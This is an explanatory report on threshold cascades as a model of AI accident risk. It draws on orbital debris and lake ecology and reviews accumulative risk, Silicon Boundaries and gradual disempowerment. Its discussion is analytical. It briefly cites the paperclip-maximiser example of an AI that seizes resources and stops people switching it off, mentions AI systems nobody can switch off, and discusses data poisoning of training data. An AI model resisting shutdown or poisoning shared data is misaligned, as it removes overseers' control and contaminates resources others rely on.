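# Can AI damage shared environments past a point of no return? Threshold cascades as a model of AI accident risk

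## What makes damage to a shared environment a threshold cascade

A threshold cascade is a chain of damage that sustains itself once conditions pass a certain point, called the threshold or tipping point, because each piece of damage then causes on average more than one further piece. Below the threshold, a disturbance does some harm and dies out. The standard example is orbital debris. If low orbits become crowded enough, satellites break up into fragments that break up more satellites, faster than the upper atmosphere can remove the debris. Something similar happens in shallow lakes that receive too much phosphorus from farms. The water turns green and murky, and it tends to stay murky even after the farms reduce the phosphorus they release.

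Several failures of artificial intelligence (AI) might follow the same pattern. Text written by AI systems is accumulating on the web, where developers collect training data for the next systems. People who use chatbots may stop contributing to the public sources that chatbots learned from. Attackers can plant harmful material in training data, and errors can spread between AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act on the world to carry out tasks over many steps. Treating these failures as threshold cascades is an analogy drawn from orbital mechanics, ecology, climate science and other fields. It is not an established theory of AI accidents, and it may fit only some of these failures. Orbits and lakes are the place to begin because researchers have studied both for decades and the conditions for a cascade are easiest to see there.

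### Orbit as a commons

A commons is a resource that many parties use and none controls alone. Low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km, is one. *Tipping Points of Space Debris in Low Earth Orbit* (Nomura, Rella and colleagues, 2024) calls it exhaustible, because one operator's use leaves less for others, and non-excludable, because keeping anybody out is costly. Debris is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than whoever caused it.

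Suppose a company owns 5 of the 100 satellites in a band of altitude and leaves a dead satellite there to save the fuel needed to bring it down. If the added collision risk is spread evenly across the satellites, the other operators bear about 95% of it, while the company keeps all of the saving. Every operator faces the same trade-off, so Nomura and colleagues see little incentive for any single actor to pay to remove debris or produce less of it.

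Debris also travels far from whoever made it. *Space Sustainability* (2026) describes an accidental collision just below 800 km whose fragments spread across altitudes from 200 km to 1,700 km, nearly the whole of low Earth orbit.

A cascade also requires damage that causes further damage. A congested road is a commons where each extra car slows everyone else, but it isn't a cascade, because the jam clears when the drivers go home.

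### How debris makes more debris

In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, proposed that orbit could become so crowded that collisions would set off further collisions, a runaway process now called Kessler syndrome. Fragments meet intact objects (working satellites, dead ones, spent rocket stages) at several kilometres per second, and a hard enough hit breaks the intact object into a cloud of new fragments. Air drag counteracts this because even several hundred kilometres up, a trace of atmosphere slows fragments until they fall and burn up. That takes months or a few years at low altitudes, but can take decades or centuries at 800 km.

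Most fragments are too light to break up a satellite. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler, 2025) estimates how many are heavy enough. At 10 km/s, a fragment can shatter an object up to about 1,250 times its own mass, so a 0.68 kg piece can break up an 850 kg satellite. Lewis and Kessler counted the fragments above that limit from six shattered spacecraft, four in orbit and two in ground tests. Each breakup produced between 25 and 145, with a median of 112. Six spacecraft is a small sample, but Lewis and Kessler identify a larger gap in the lack of good data on how the upper stages of rockets break up at such speeds.

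One break-up therefore produces about 112 fragments that could each cause another. It does not follow that 112 more break-ups happen, since nearly all of these fragments fall out of orbit without hitting anything large. The critical density is the density of intact objects at which, on average, exactly one of them does. Wu (2025), in *A Framework for Space Safety Analysis*, restates Kessler's condition for it:

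S = 1 / (σ_f × V × N₀ × τ)

- S is the critical density, in intact objects per unit of volume.
- σ_f is the collision area between an intact object and a fragment. Lewis and Kessler use 18 m² for the objects now in orbit.
- V is the average relative speed, about 7.5 km/s.
- N₀ is the number of fragments from one break-up that could destroy another satellite, about 112.
- τ is the typical time a fragment stays up before drag removes it.

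Each second, a fragment sweeps through a volume of σ_f × V. Multiplying that volume by the density of intact objects gives the fragment's hits per second, multiplying by τ gives its hits over a lifetime, and multiplying by N₀ gives the number of new break-ups that one break-up causes. The formula sets that number equal to one. With Lewis and Kessler's values and an assumed fragment life of ten years, the critical density is one intact object per 4.8 million cubic kilometres, or one in a cube about 170 km on a side, so orbit can be almost empty and still be critical. If fragments last twenty years, the critical density halves.

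The number of new break-ups each break-up causes is an example of loop gain, the amount of further change that one unit of change causes in one pass around a feedback loop. If the gain is 0.9, one break-up leads to 0.9 more on average, those lead to 0.81, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 break-ups, counting the original, and then the chain stops. At 0.95 the total is 20. At 1.1 the series has no finite sum, and the chain has no limit as long as conditions stay the same.

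Heavy damage is poor evidence that a system has crossed a threshold. With a loop gain of 0.9, every accident ends up ten times its original size, yet the system has not crossed the threshold. Conversely, a chain that has crossed it may look harmless for a long time. At a loop gain of 1.1, each round is only a tenth larger than the one before, so doubling takes about seven rounds, and a round of orbital collisions can last as long as the fragments stay in orbit.

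Lewis and Kessler distinguish two thresholds, and the names they give them invite confusion. Wu writes the level at which fragments settle as

S_f = (S² × σ_i × V × N₀ × τ) / (1 − S × σ_f × V × N₀ × τ)

where S is now the actual density of intact objects, S_f is the density of dangerous fragments, and σ_i is the collision area between two intact objects. (Lewis and Kessler print σ_i in the denominator as well, apparently a slip, since the critical number they derive from it contains σ_f.) The top line counts the fragments that come from intact objects hitting each other. The bottom line is one minus the loop gain, just as in the sum above. As the loop gain nears 1, the bottom line nears zero and the settling level goes to infinity. That is the runaway threshold.

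A region is "unstable" if it has fewer fragments today than the level at which they would settle, so its debris will rise for a time and then level off. On Lewis and Kessler's values for 2025, including their assumption of one dangerous fragment for every two intact objects, the unstable threshold is about 13% of the runaway threshold. A region can therefore be unstable with a loop gain of 0.13. Because debris in such a region will not grow without limit, this report counts only crossing the runaway threshold as a cascade.

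### How much of orbit has crossed the line

Lewis and Kessler applied both thresholds to the March 2025 catalogue, which held over 12,000 intact objects below 1,020 km. They found that the population exceeded the unstable threshold at every altitude between 420 km and 1,000 km (their results and conclusions give 420 km as the lower limit, but their abstract gives 400 km). It was at or above the runaway threshold between 520 km and 620 km, and well above it from 620 km to 1,000 km. When Kessler and Phillip Anz-Meador made the same calculation with 1999 data, the runaway zone below 1,020 km extended only from 800 km to 970 km. The thresholds have hardly moved since then, but the number of active satellites has grown from about 1,000 to nearly 12,000.

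The calculation treats all of them as unable to steer, though many can. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, accepts that this probably made the 2025 result too pessimistic, mainly because so much of the catalogue consisted of Starlink satellites, which do manoeuvre to avoid collisions. The 2026 paper rebuilds the model on the generous assumptions that operators avoid 99% of collisions, only 1% of satellites fail, and each constellation flies alone in an otherwise empty orbit. Lewis tested 16 constellations, some already in orbit and many only planned, and varied the satellite design where it was uncertain. Six of the 16 may still exceed their runaway threshold, and three more exceed the unstable one.

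Whether a constellation exceeds its thresholds depends on its altitude as well as its size, because fragments stay in orbit longer where the air is thinner. Eutelsat Next, with 528 satellites, is over its unstable threshold, while a planned Starlink service with 15,000 is under both its unstable and runaway thresholds, largely because it would orbit lower. For satellites like Amazon's, Lewis estimates that the runaway threshold at an altitude of 1,800 km is less than one satellite.

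Dodging lowers the loop gain only while operators can control their satellites. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculated how soon a possible collision would occur if all manoeuvres stopped, for instance after a severe solar storm. That time fell from 164 days in 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025. Their count includes any pass within 10 m between two satellites, so some of these would be near misses. The trend is still clear, and it means much of the present safety depends on operators' continuous work.

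Other models give different limits. *Low-Earth Orbit Faces a Spiraling Debris Threat*, an article in Scientific American, puts the limit for all of low Earth orbit at about 72,000 satellites under current debris conditions. Given Lewis's results, that figure is best read as an average over very different altitudes and designs. All of these models have a threshold, but no single number describes it.

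### Three tests for a tipping point

The debris case so far has a feedback and a threshold. Writers in many fields use "tipping point" without requiring both. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) surveys the term's history in mathematics, ecology, climate science and the social sciences in order to tighten its usage. Its definition requires self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence.

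They require self-reinforcing feedback to be strong as well as present. They write the size of a disturbance after one more turn of the loop as Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t), where g is the loop gain, and require g to be at least 1. Arctic sea ice feedback falls below this threshold. Warming of 1 °C removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker sea then absorbs enough sunlight to warm the region by another 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If this is treated as a loop gain of 0.3 to 0.5, the feedback substantially amplifies the initial degree of warming, but the total levels off at between 1.4 and 2 degrees.

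Threshold behaviour means that a small further change in conditions produces a large change in the system's state. Smartphone adoption had network feedbacks and locked people in, but Abrams and colleagues don't count it as a threshold cascade because it never showed a sharp threshold. They also warn against quoting thresholds as single numbers. The share of deforestation at which the Amazon rainforest would die back, often given as 40%, depends on temperature, rainfall, fire and carbon dioxide. The forest might survive the loss of half its trees under some conditions and collapse after losing a fifth under others. Lewis's constellations show that the threshold in orbit also depends on conditions.

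Persistence means that a changed system does not return to its earlier state by itself when the original pressure goes away. The shallow lake illustrates this better than orbit does. Phosphorus from fields and sewage feeds algae, which cloud the water and shade out the plants on the lake bed. Those plants had been holding the sediment down and competing with the algae for food. Dead algae enrich the mud, and as the bottom water loses oxygen, the mud releases phosphorus too. Fish that eat the tiny animals grazing on the algae replace the predators that used to keep those fish in check. These changes keep the water cloudy even when less phosphorus flows in from fields and sewage.

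Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lake turns murky when the yearly inflow of phosphorus passes 100 units. Bringing the inflow back to 95 doesn't clear the water, because the mud and the fish now keep it murky. The water may clear only when the inflow drops to 40. The gap between 100 and 40 is an example of hysteresis, which means that reversing a change requires reducing the pressure well below the level that caused it. The Resilience Alliance, in *Lake eutrophication, Denmark*, lists the shallow lakes of Denmark as a demonstrated case, with a clear state, a murky state, and a shift that is "reversible with hysteresis".

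Lakes differ in how readily they recover from phosphorus pollution. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, sorted them into reversible lakes, which recover in proportion to the cut in phosphorus; hysteretic lakes, which recover only after an extreme cut lasting some time; and irreversible lakes, which cutting phosphorus alone cannot restore. A lake can also stay murky because phosphorus is still entering it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, in *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, traces the problem to farm soils so rich in phosphorus that they keep leaking it into the water. This can look like hysteresis, but the remedy has to address the soils.

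Orbital debris also shows a form of hysteresis. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, uses a one-equation model in which objects arrive by launch, leave at a fixed percentage each year, and multiply through collisions that increase with the square of their number. With one plausible set of values, the number of objects keeps growing once it passes 50,000, even if all launches stop, and after that only removing objects helps. Below 50,000, stopping launches still lets the number fall, so there can be a period when the launch rate is high enough to lead to a runaway but the damage is not yet locked in. The model starts from 20,000 objects. Its results are sensitive to the values chosen. When Forethought raises the share of objects leaving each year from 5% to 12%, the runaway disappears and the population settles near 35,000.

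Abrams and colleagues treat persistence as a matter of degree, and they grade it by what it would take to undo the change.

- Effectively irreversible changes last far longer than anyone can plan for, or need conditions that nobody could plausibly create. Ice sheets would take millennia to return even after aggressive cuts in emissions.
- Changes that are practically difficult to reverse could in theory go back, at great economic, technical or social cost. Restoring a murky lake belongs here, with its deep cuts in nutrients and perhaps dredging of the mud.
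- Changes that are reversible with intervention yield fairly quickly to deliberate effort. The example is a communication platform that everyone has joined, and that users could leave if they agreed on where to go.

Abrams and colleagues hold that only prevention makes sense when damage is effectively irreversible, while reversible damage allows policymakers to monitor and adjust. The reversibility of orbital debris varies with altitude. In 1985 the United States shattered a satellite at 525 km, and all of its catalogued fragments had fallen out of orbit within about 15 years. A large share of the fragments from a 2007 break-up at 860 km will remain in orbit for decades or centuries.

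### Three routes to tipping

A system can reach its tipping point in different ways. The familiar one is slow pressure, which mathematicians call bifurcation-induced tipping. Conditions gradually worsen until the old state no longer exists. For example, fresh water can weaken an ocean current until the circulation can't sustain itself. Steadily adding satellites to a band of orbit is the same kind of pressure.

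Fast change can tip a system that slow change of the same size would leave intact. Abrams and colleagues give the example of ecosystems that might adapt to a gradual rise in carbon dioxide but die back under a rapid one. The old state remains available throughout, but it shifts with conditions faster than the system can follow. If a system responds slowly, the pressure can also exceed the threshold briefly without tipping it, as long as the pressure retreats before the shift takes hold.

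The remaining route is random shocks, where a run of bad luck pushes the system over although average conditions never crossed a threshold. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (Behera, Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) showed that this can happen with orbital debris. Earlier models tracked average numbers of satellites and fragments, so in those models a runaway starts only when average growth exceeds average removal. The 2026 model instead treats each launch, collision and re-entry as random. Close to the critical point, and over long periods, the fluctuations compound instead of cancelling out, because every extra fragment raises the chance of more, and a runaway can begin by chance alone. Meanwhile, the number of satellites may look steady while the number of fragments gradually rises. The result is a theorem about a simplified orbit, in which each collision produces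 one dangerous fragment per satellite destroyed, so it shows that this route exists but not how likely it is in a real orbit.

The routes can combine, since slow pressure reduces the size of the shock needed to cross the threshold. A system under slow pressure may also recover more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Fast change and random shocks do not produce this warning sign.

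### How the model case gets overstated

Orbital debris has the clearest mechanism and the best mathematics of any candidate for a threshold cascade. Even so, the evidence falls well short of supporting the usual picture, in which one collision sets off a chain that closes off access to space.

Part of the difficulty is that these cascades can be slow. Thiele and colleagues note that the early phase of a "runaway" takes decades to centuries to develop. Nomura and colleagues find that debris congestion could arrive in less than 200 years. In Lewis and Kessler's model, the number of fragments becomes infinite only over an infinite time, and only if operators keep replacing the satellites they lose. In this literature, "abrupt" means fast relative to the system's own history, so the collapse of an ice sheet counts as abrupt even though it takes thousands of years.

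The present growth of debris is also weaker evidence of a cascade than it seems. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reported that debris would keep increasing even without another launch, because break-ups add fragments faster than drag removes them, and it linked this to Kessler syndrome. But most break-ups aren't caused by debris. Nomura and colleagues attribute about 10% of recorded break-up fragments to collisions, 25% to deliberate anti-satellite action, and 65% to explosions and other causes. ESA (2026) also found that non-collision break-ups are still the dominant source. An old fuel tank, for example, can burst without being hit by a fragment. Debris growth from such break-ups is a problem in its own right, but it is compatible with a loop gain far below 1.

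Most rockets could still pass through low orbit on their way out after a severe accidental cascade, according to a Forethought note. The passage takes about 500 seconds, and at today's debris levels about one mission-ending hit is expected per two million launches. In the note's pessimistic scenario, the risk is 10,000 times higher, or 0.005 expected hits per launch, so each success would require about 0.5% more launches. In an extreme case with fifty times more mass in orbit, there would be 0.25 expected hits per launch. About 78% of rockets would then get through, and each successful launch would cost at least 28% more, excluding the value of lost cargo.

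These numbers are rough, and Forethought adds that launching without shielding would become impossible not far beyond the extreme case. It argues that there is a ceiling because collisions grind debris into smaller pieces. Smaller pieces do less damage, and drag removes them sooner, within days for the finest dust.

Satellites face a greater risk than rockets because they stay in the danger zone for years. In the same pessimistic scenario, where debris barely affects rockets, Forethought expects a typical satellite to take about two mission-ending hits a year. The cascade would ruin low orbit for satellites, but rockets could still pass through it. For any commons, damage past a threshold seems best understood as destroying particular uses, and which uses survive has to be determined case by case.

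### Accidents and deliberate harm

Forethought distinguishes debris that builds up unintentionally from debris that somebody spreads on purpose, which worries the author more. A state could release material already ground to the most harmful size. Such an attack could be catastrophic without being a cascade, because the damage would depend on how much material the state launched and would not require feedback. Drag would keep removing the material, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it.

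Once fragments exist, though, their origin doesn't affect what they hit. The 2007 break-up at 860 km was a Chinese anti-satellite test on one of China's own defunct spacecraft, Fengyun-1C. It left more than 3,500 catalogued fragments, which endanger every satellite that crosses their path, whoever operates it. Intent explains the initial damage and matters a great deal for deterrence and blame, but whether the damage then spreads depends on the loop gain.

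Data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly, raises the same issue for AI. It is an attack, so a strict definition of accidents would exclude it, but it is relevant here because the attacker contaminates a resource others rely on. Developers who collect text from the public web did not choose this risk, just as satellite operators did not choose the 2007 test. Some developers may unknowingly copy the poisoned material into new datasets, and that further spread is accidental. However many developers it affects, the contamination is a cascade only if poisoned data gives rise to more poisoned data, with a loop gain of at least 1.

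## The case that AI can push shared systems past a point of no return

Data poisoning would damage one shared system, but the boldest version of the tipping view covers most of what a society depends on: power grids, markets, elections, and people's trust in what they read. Its proponents argue that AI can weaken several of these together, without any single event that raises alarm, until a crisis that society could once have recovered from causes permanent damage.

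### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might cause either outcome. The decisive hypothesis, which she regards as the conventional view, is that a single abrupt event would cause it. The standard example is a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips. It seizes the world's resources to make more of them and stops people from switching it off, because that would end production.

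Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience (its ability to absorb a disturbance and carry on) until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers usually class these disruptions, such as misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical or social. Kasirzadeh objects to treating them separately from existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who left Google to warn about existential risk, has said that his concerns differ from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's social harms, and that he didn't consider hers existentially serious. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the harms Gebru criticizes could be early stages of the kind of catastrophe Hinton warns about.

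Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a major total. The process combines two of the routes to tipping, slow pressure and a final shock.

Accumulation alone doesn't produce a threshold. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper on everyday chatbot use, counts a risk as accumulative if it develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. Repetition alone would qualify. If chatbots slightly mislead a million people a day, the total harm is large, but it rises in proportion to use and stops rising when use stops. Kasirzadeh needs harms that also reduce society's ability to recover from the next harm.

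### A collapse in 2040

Her main illustration is a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are used in nearly every part of daily life.

By then, deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and convincing forgeries have damaged trust in private messages too. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs.

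Feedback makes several of these problems worse. A government that increases surveillance meets resistance, responds with more surveillance, and weakens democratic institutions with each round. People who have been manipulated become easier to manipulate again. The gains from automation go mostly to those who can already afford to adapt, so inequality widens. Kasirzadeh describes the loops within each system more fully than the links between systems, most of which appear only when the crisis begins.

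The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents at once. The collapse then proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Blackouts cut off essential services and leave billions of people in the dark.
2. Financial markets, which AI-driven manipulation had already destabilised, collapse.
3. The economic losses lead to protests and riots.
4. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which hampers efforts to restore order.
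5. Minor faults in AI systems become serious under the volatile conditions and spread to healthcare and communications.
6. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

An example with invented numbers shows how a weakened society could fail after a shock that a healthy one would survive. Suppose each unrepaired failure causes 0.2 new failures a day, and repair crews can fix 10 a day. After a shock that causes 40 failures, 8 new ones appear each day, so the crews clear the backlog. After a shock that causes 60, 12 new ones appear each day, and the backlog keeps growing. The threshold is 50 failures, at which new ones appear as fast as crews can fix them. If years of distrust and lost skills then reduce the crews' capacity to 6 a day, the threshold falls to 30, and the crews can no longer clear the backlog from a shock of 40.

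The result depends on repair capacity being fixed. If help arrives in proportion to the damage, so that crews fix a quarter of the backlog each day however large it is, repair always outpaces new failures and there is no threshold. A local disaster often attracts this kind of help from unharmed places. The attack in the 2040 scenario leaves fewer such places because it hits three continents at once.

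But this also makes the scenario a poor test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but an attack that blacks out three continents would be a catastrophe even today, so the story can't show how much the earlier erosion contributed. A better test would start with something today's societies survive, such as a blackout in one country, and explain why the society of 2040 would not survive it.

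Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weak evidence that they cause permanent collapse, because trade and travel recovered. She also considers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to predict, and answers that the complexity is realistic and that monitoring could track critical thresholds. She leaves it to other work to estimate those thresholds, simulate the hypothesis on computers and test its feedbacks against historical data.

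### Silicon Boundaries

One attempt to locate such thresholds comes from people who work on climate and finance. Ben Caldecott directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group at the University of Oxford, and Jakob Thomä heads its partner, Theia Finance Labs. In March 2026 they published a slide report modelled on planetary boundaries, the limits that environmental scientists have proposed for pressures on the Earth. Thomä and Caldecott (2026), in *Silicon Boundaries*, define a silicon boundary as the point past which AI and related technologies do more to destabilise society than their benefits can make up for. The related technologies include social media, robotics and quantum computing. They sort the boundaries into nine categories:

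- **Information integrity and shared reality:** synthetic media, and AI agents that pose as people.
- **Social cohesion and connectedness:** polarisation, loneliness, and screens replacing time spent together.
- **Political stability:** automated propaganda and targeted manipulation.
- **Economic participation and distributional stability:** displaced workers and winner-takes-all markets.
- **Physical and mental health:** compulsive use, and errors by medical AI.
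- **Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence:** autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, and more AI agents than institutions can monitor.
- **Financial stability and capital misallocation:** overinvestment in computing, and trading algorithms that all move the same way.
- **Rights, consent and human dignity:** mass surveillance, discrimination, and AI systems that nobody can switch off.
- **Environmental sustainability:** energy and water use, electronic waste, and mining for hardware.

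No silicon boundary has a measured value, and Thomä and Caldecott have not proposed provisional ones. In March they described the definitions and thresholds as still "under preparation". One of their diagrams gives 1.5 °C as the limit for global warming but shows question marks for silicon. It lists screen time, the penetration of digital services, and computing power as possible measures. The programme's current web page, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, puts the number of boundaries at 45, up from "over thirty" in March, and describes threshold-setting as under way. Work on planetary boundaries is much further along, and Thompson (2026), in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*, covers an annual check against them.

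The figures in the March report measure possible damage. Thomä and Caldecott estimate, for example, that mental health costs already equal about 2% of US GDP and could double under pessimistic assumptions. Such estimates don't show how much screen time or computing power would be too much.

The definition also describes something different from a tipping point. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 units, while its harm rises smoothly with use. Society crosses the boundary when the harm passes 10, but the harm doesn't jump at that point, and cutting back on use reverses it. Thomä and Caldecott say only that crossing a boundary can lead to irreversible tipping points "in some cases", and in their foreword they hope to work out how society could return to safety from boundaries it has already crossed. The launch announcement has a stronger title, *AI could push society past points of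 no return, new research warns* (Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, 2026). It also quotes Caldecott placing the boundary where AI "begins to erode" something society needs, such as trust or working institutions, though that erosion could begin long before the harms exceed the benefits.

The framework does, however, include a possible tipping mechanism. Thomä says in the announcement that boundaries reinforce one another and can move. Regulation, digital literacy and robust institutions push them outwards, so that society can absorb more AI, and weaker institutions bring them closer. If AI weakens those institutions, more use lowers the amount society can safely absorb, which makes existing use more damaging. This feedback could run away if it were strong enough. Thomä and Caldecott list as an open question whether AI would erode or improve the conditions for its own safe use. In "Goldilocks",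 one of their four scenarios, the benefits more than offset the harms.

*What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) is the first application of the framework to a company, and it illustrates what the framework can do without thresholds. It reports that the AI developer Anthropic directly touches 20 of the 45 boundaries. Anthropic's record may ease the pressure on 4 of these, may add to it on 8, and points both ways on the other 8. These judgements of direction don't measure how close society is to any boundary, and the accompanying charts of AI use and safe limits carry the label "not estimates".

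### Why linked systems pass failures on

The general case for cascades between systems doesn't depend on AI. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) review research on catastrophes that might kill 10% or more of humanity. They argue that much of this research has focused on hazards, such as an asteroid or a new pathogen, and neglected how the world responds to them. A hazard does more damage when society is vulnerable to it, and amplification can make the catastrophe much larger than the hazard's direct impact. When food prices jump, for instance, countries often restrict exports to protect their own supply, which usually drives prices up further.

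Links between systems reduce the harm from small shocks but increase the harm from large ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall because the others hold it up, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade similarly lets a country with a poor harvest buy food elsewhere, but it exposes every importer when a major supplier fails. A long run of small shocks without disaster is therefore weak evidence of how a tightly linked system would handle a large one.

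They identify two further trends that increase vulnerability. The first is a loss of diversity. The world relies on a few staple grains, which a few companies and countries dominate, so there are fewer alternatives if one of them fails. The second is dependence on technology that no individual fully understands. As a society adopts more complex systems, it often loses the knowledge and equipment for the simpler ones they replaced. Companies and governments keep adding to these vulnerabilities because they gain from efficiency now, while everyone shares the risk. Satellite operators in a crowded orbit have a similar incentive.

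Arnscheidt and colleagues explain collapse by picturing the world as a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, the ball rolls back. As the world loses resilience, the valley gets shallower, and a smaller push can send the ball over the ridge into another valley, where it stays. They call this picture vastly oversimplified and point out that amplification can happen without a tipping point. For example, two disasters that strike together can do more damage than they would separately, even if neither sets off a runaway process.

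They suggest that social and economic destabilisation could make AI's effects catastrophic well before machines match human intelligence. They cite Kasirzadeh, among others, for this claim, so their agreement adds little independent evidence for the AI case.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument has three premises. The first is that the systems AI affects are coupled, so a failure in one damages others. The second is that once enough has failed, feedback creates damage faster than people can repair it. The third is that lost resilience doesn't return when the pressure eases. If all three are true of the same systems at the same time, a large enough shock will push the damage past a point of no return. The second premise explains why damage reinforces itself beyond a threshold, and the third explains why it persists.

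Coupling has the best support, and the evidence is direct. In 2021 a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal, costing billions of dollars in lost trade, but salvage crews freed it within a week and traffic resumed. Cases like this show that failures spread, which can happen even when the loop gain is far below 1.

No one has shown that feedback would cause damage faster than people could repair it. Kasirzadeh names plausible loops but doesn't estimate the strength of any of them. Her real examples of cascades include power failures that spread through a grid, and engineers have generally been able to restore the power. Damage is more likely to exceed repair if many systems fail together and need the same engineers, money and political attention. Whether AI makes such simultaneous failures more likely is an empirical question, and the 2040 scenario assumes that it does.

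The claim that resilience doesn't return is weakest at the scale of civilisation. Arnscheidt and colleagues consider it unclear whether humanity could recover from a global collapse. Survivors would lack the easily reached fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution, though they could scavenge metal from ruined cities. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), adopts the division into decisive and accumulative risks, but it also cites an argument that a collapse with no eventual rebuilding, though possible, is extremely unlikely. The claim is easier to believe on a smaller scale. A hospital that has relied on AI diagnosis for twenty years may have few doctors left who can manage without it. Training replacements takes years, so the loss would be hard to reverse, though far less severe than the end of civilisation.

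Much of the support for the second and third premises comes from analogy with ecosystems, the climate and power grids. The analogy is weakest on repair, because a society, unlike a lake, can notice damage and respond by passing laws, retraining workers or abandoning a product. Societies can also respond badly, as the export restrictions show, so human adaptation could either reduce the damage or make it worse. The argument makes it reasonable to think that AI could tip some shared systems, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely that is, and tipping one system would be far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

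### What would count against the view

Several findings would weaken the case. If recovery from comparable disruptions took no longer as AI use spread, resilience would probably not be eroding. If AI failures in one sector rarely spread to others that also used AI heavily, the coupling between sectors would be too weak to matter. Damage that rose in proportion to AI use over a wide range would suggest there was no threshold in that range. The most direct evidence that the damage doesn't persist would be a society that cut back a harmful use of AI and soon regained what it had lost, without cutting that use far below the level at which the damage began.

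The view can be hard to refute as its holders state it, because a system that hasn't collapsed may still be losing resilience unnoticed. If a country uses a great deal of AI and stays stable, a defender can also say that its institutions pushed the boundary outwards. The remedy is to name, before the results are in, the indicator and the level that would signal trouble. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group plans both indicators and expert scoring over its three-year programme. Expert scores would at least commit people to a position, though they would still be opinions about where a boundary lies until someone compared them with what happened.

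## The case that the damage is gradual, contained or repairable

There are two objections to the tipping view. The first is that damage can become permanent without passing a threshold. Some researchers think AI could do enormous harm so gradually that no point of no return would stand out, which is as alarming as the tipping view. The second is that people can sometimes repair damage even after it has passed a threshold. Researchers who hold this much less alarming view expect AI to cause plenty of trouble, but think people and institutions will keep fixing what breaks, as they have with earlier technologies.

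### How people could lose influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests at least fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. People also control these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting companies.

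AI could remove people's influence over the economy and government. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so most people earn money by doing useful work and influence what the economy produces by spending it. If AI does the work, people lose both their wages and that influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the effect on governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. If machines also staffed its security forces, it would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing an order.

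Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it has tended to disappear with them. This limits the harm it can do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology whatever happened to its human followers.

A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a defence ministry automates because a rival state has, since those who hold back fall behind. This can happen without AI systems seeking power or their abilities jumping suddenly. The argument assumes that AI will become a competitive substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making.

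Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay an income to everyone who has lost a job, it solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens then rely for their living on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes.

### Why waiting for a tipping point would mislead

People might make a shrinking share of decisions even as the economy grew quickly, crime fell and public services improved. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so anyone watching wages for a warning sign would see none for years.

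Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's influence over their institutions falls by 3% a year, leaving 74% of it after 10 years and 47% after 25. Suppose also that reversing the decline takes at least half of the original influence, because people have to outvote or outspend those who profit from it. The decline then passes a point of no return in the 23rd year, without the sudden change in behaviour that people watching for a tipping point would expect to see.

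On this view, it is better to measure human influence directly and act on the trend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular content that people create.

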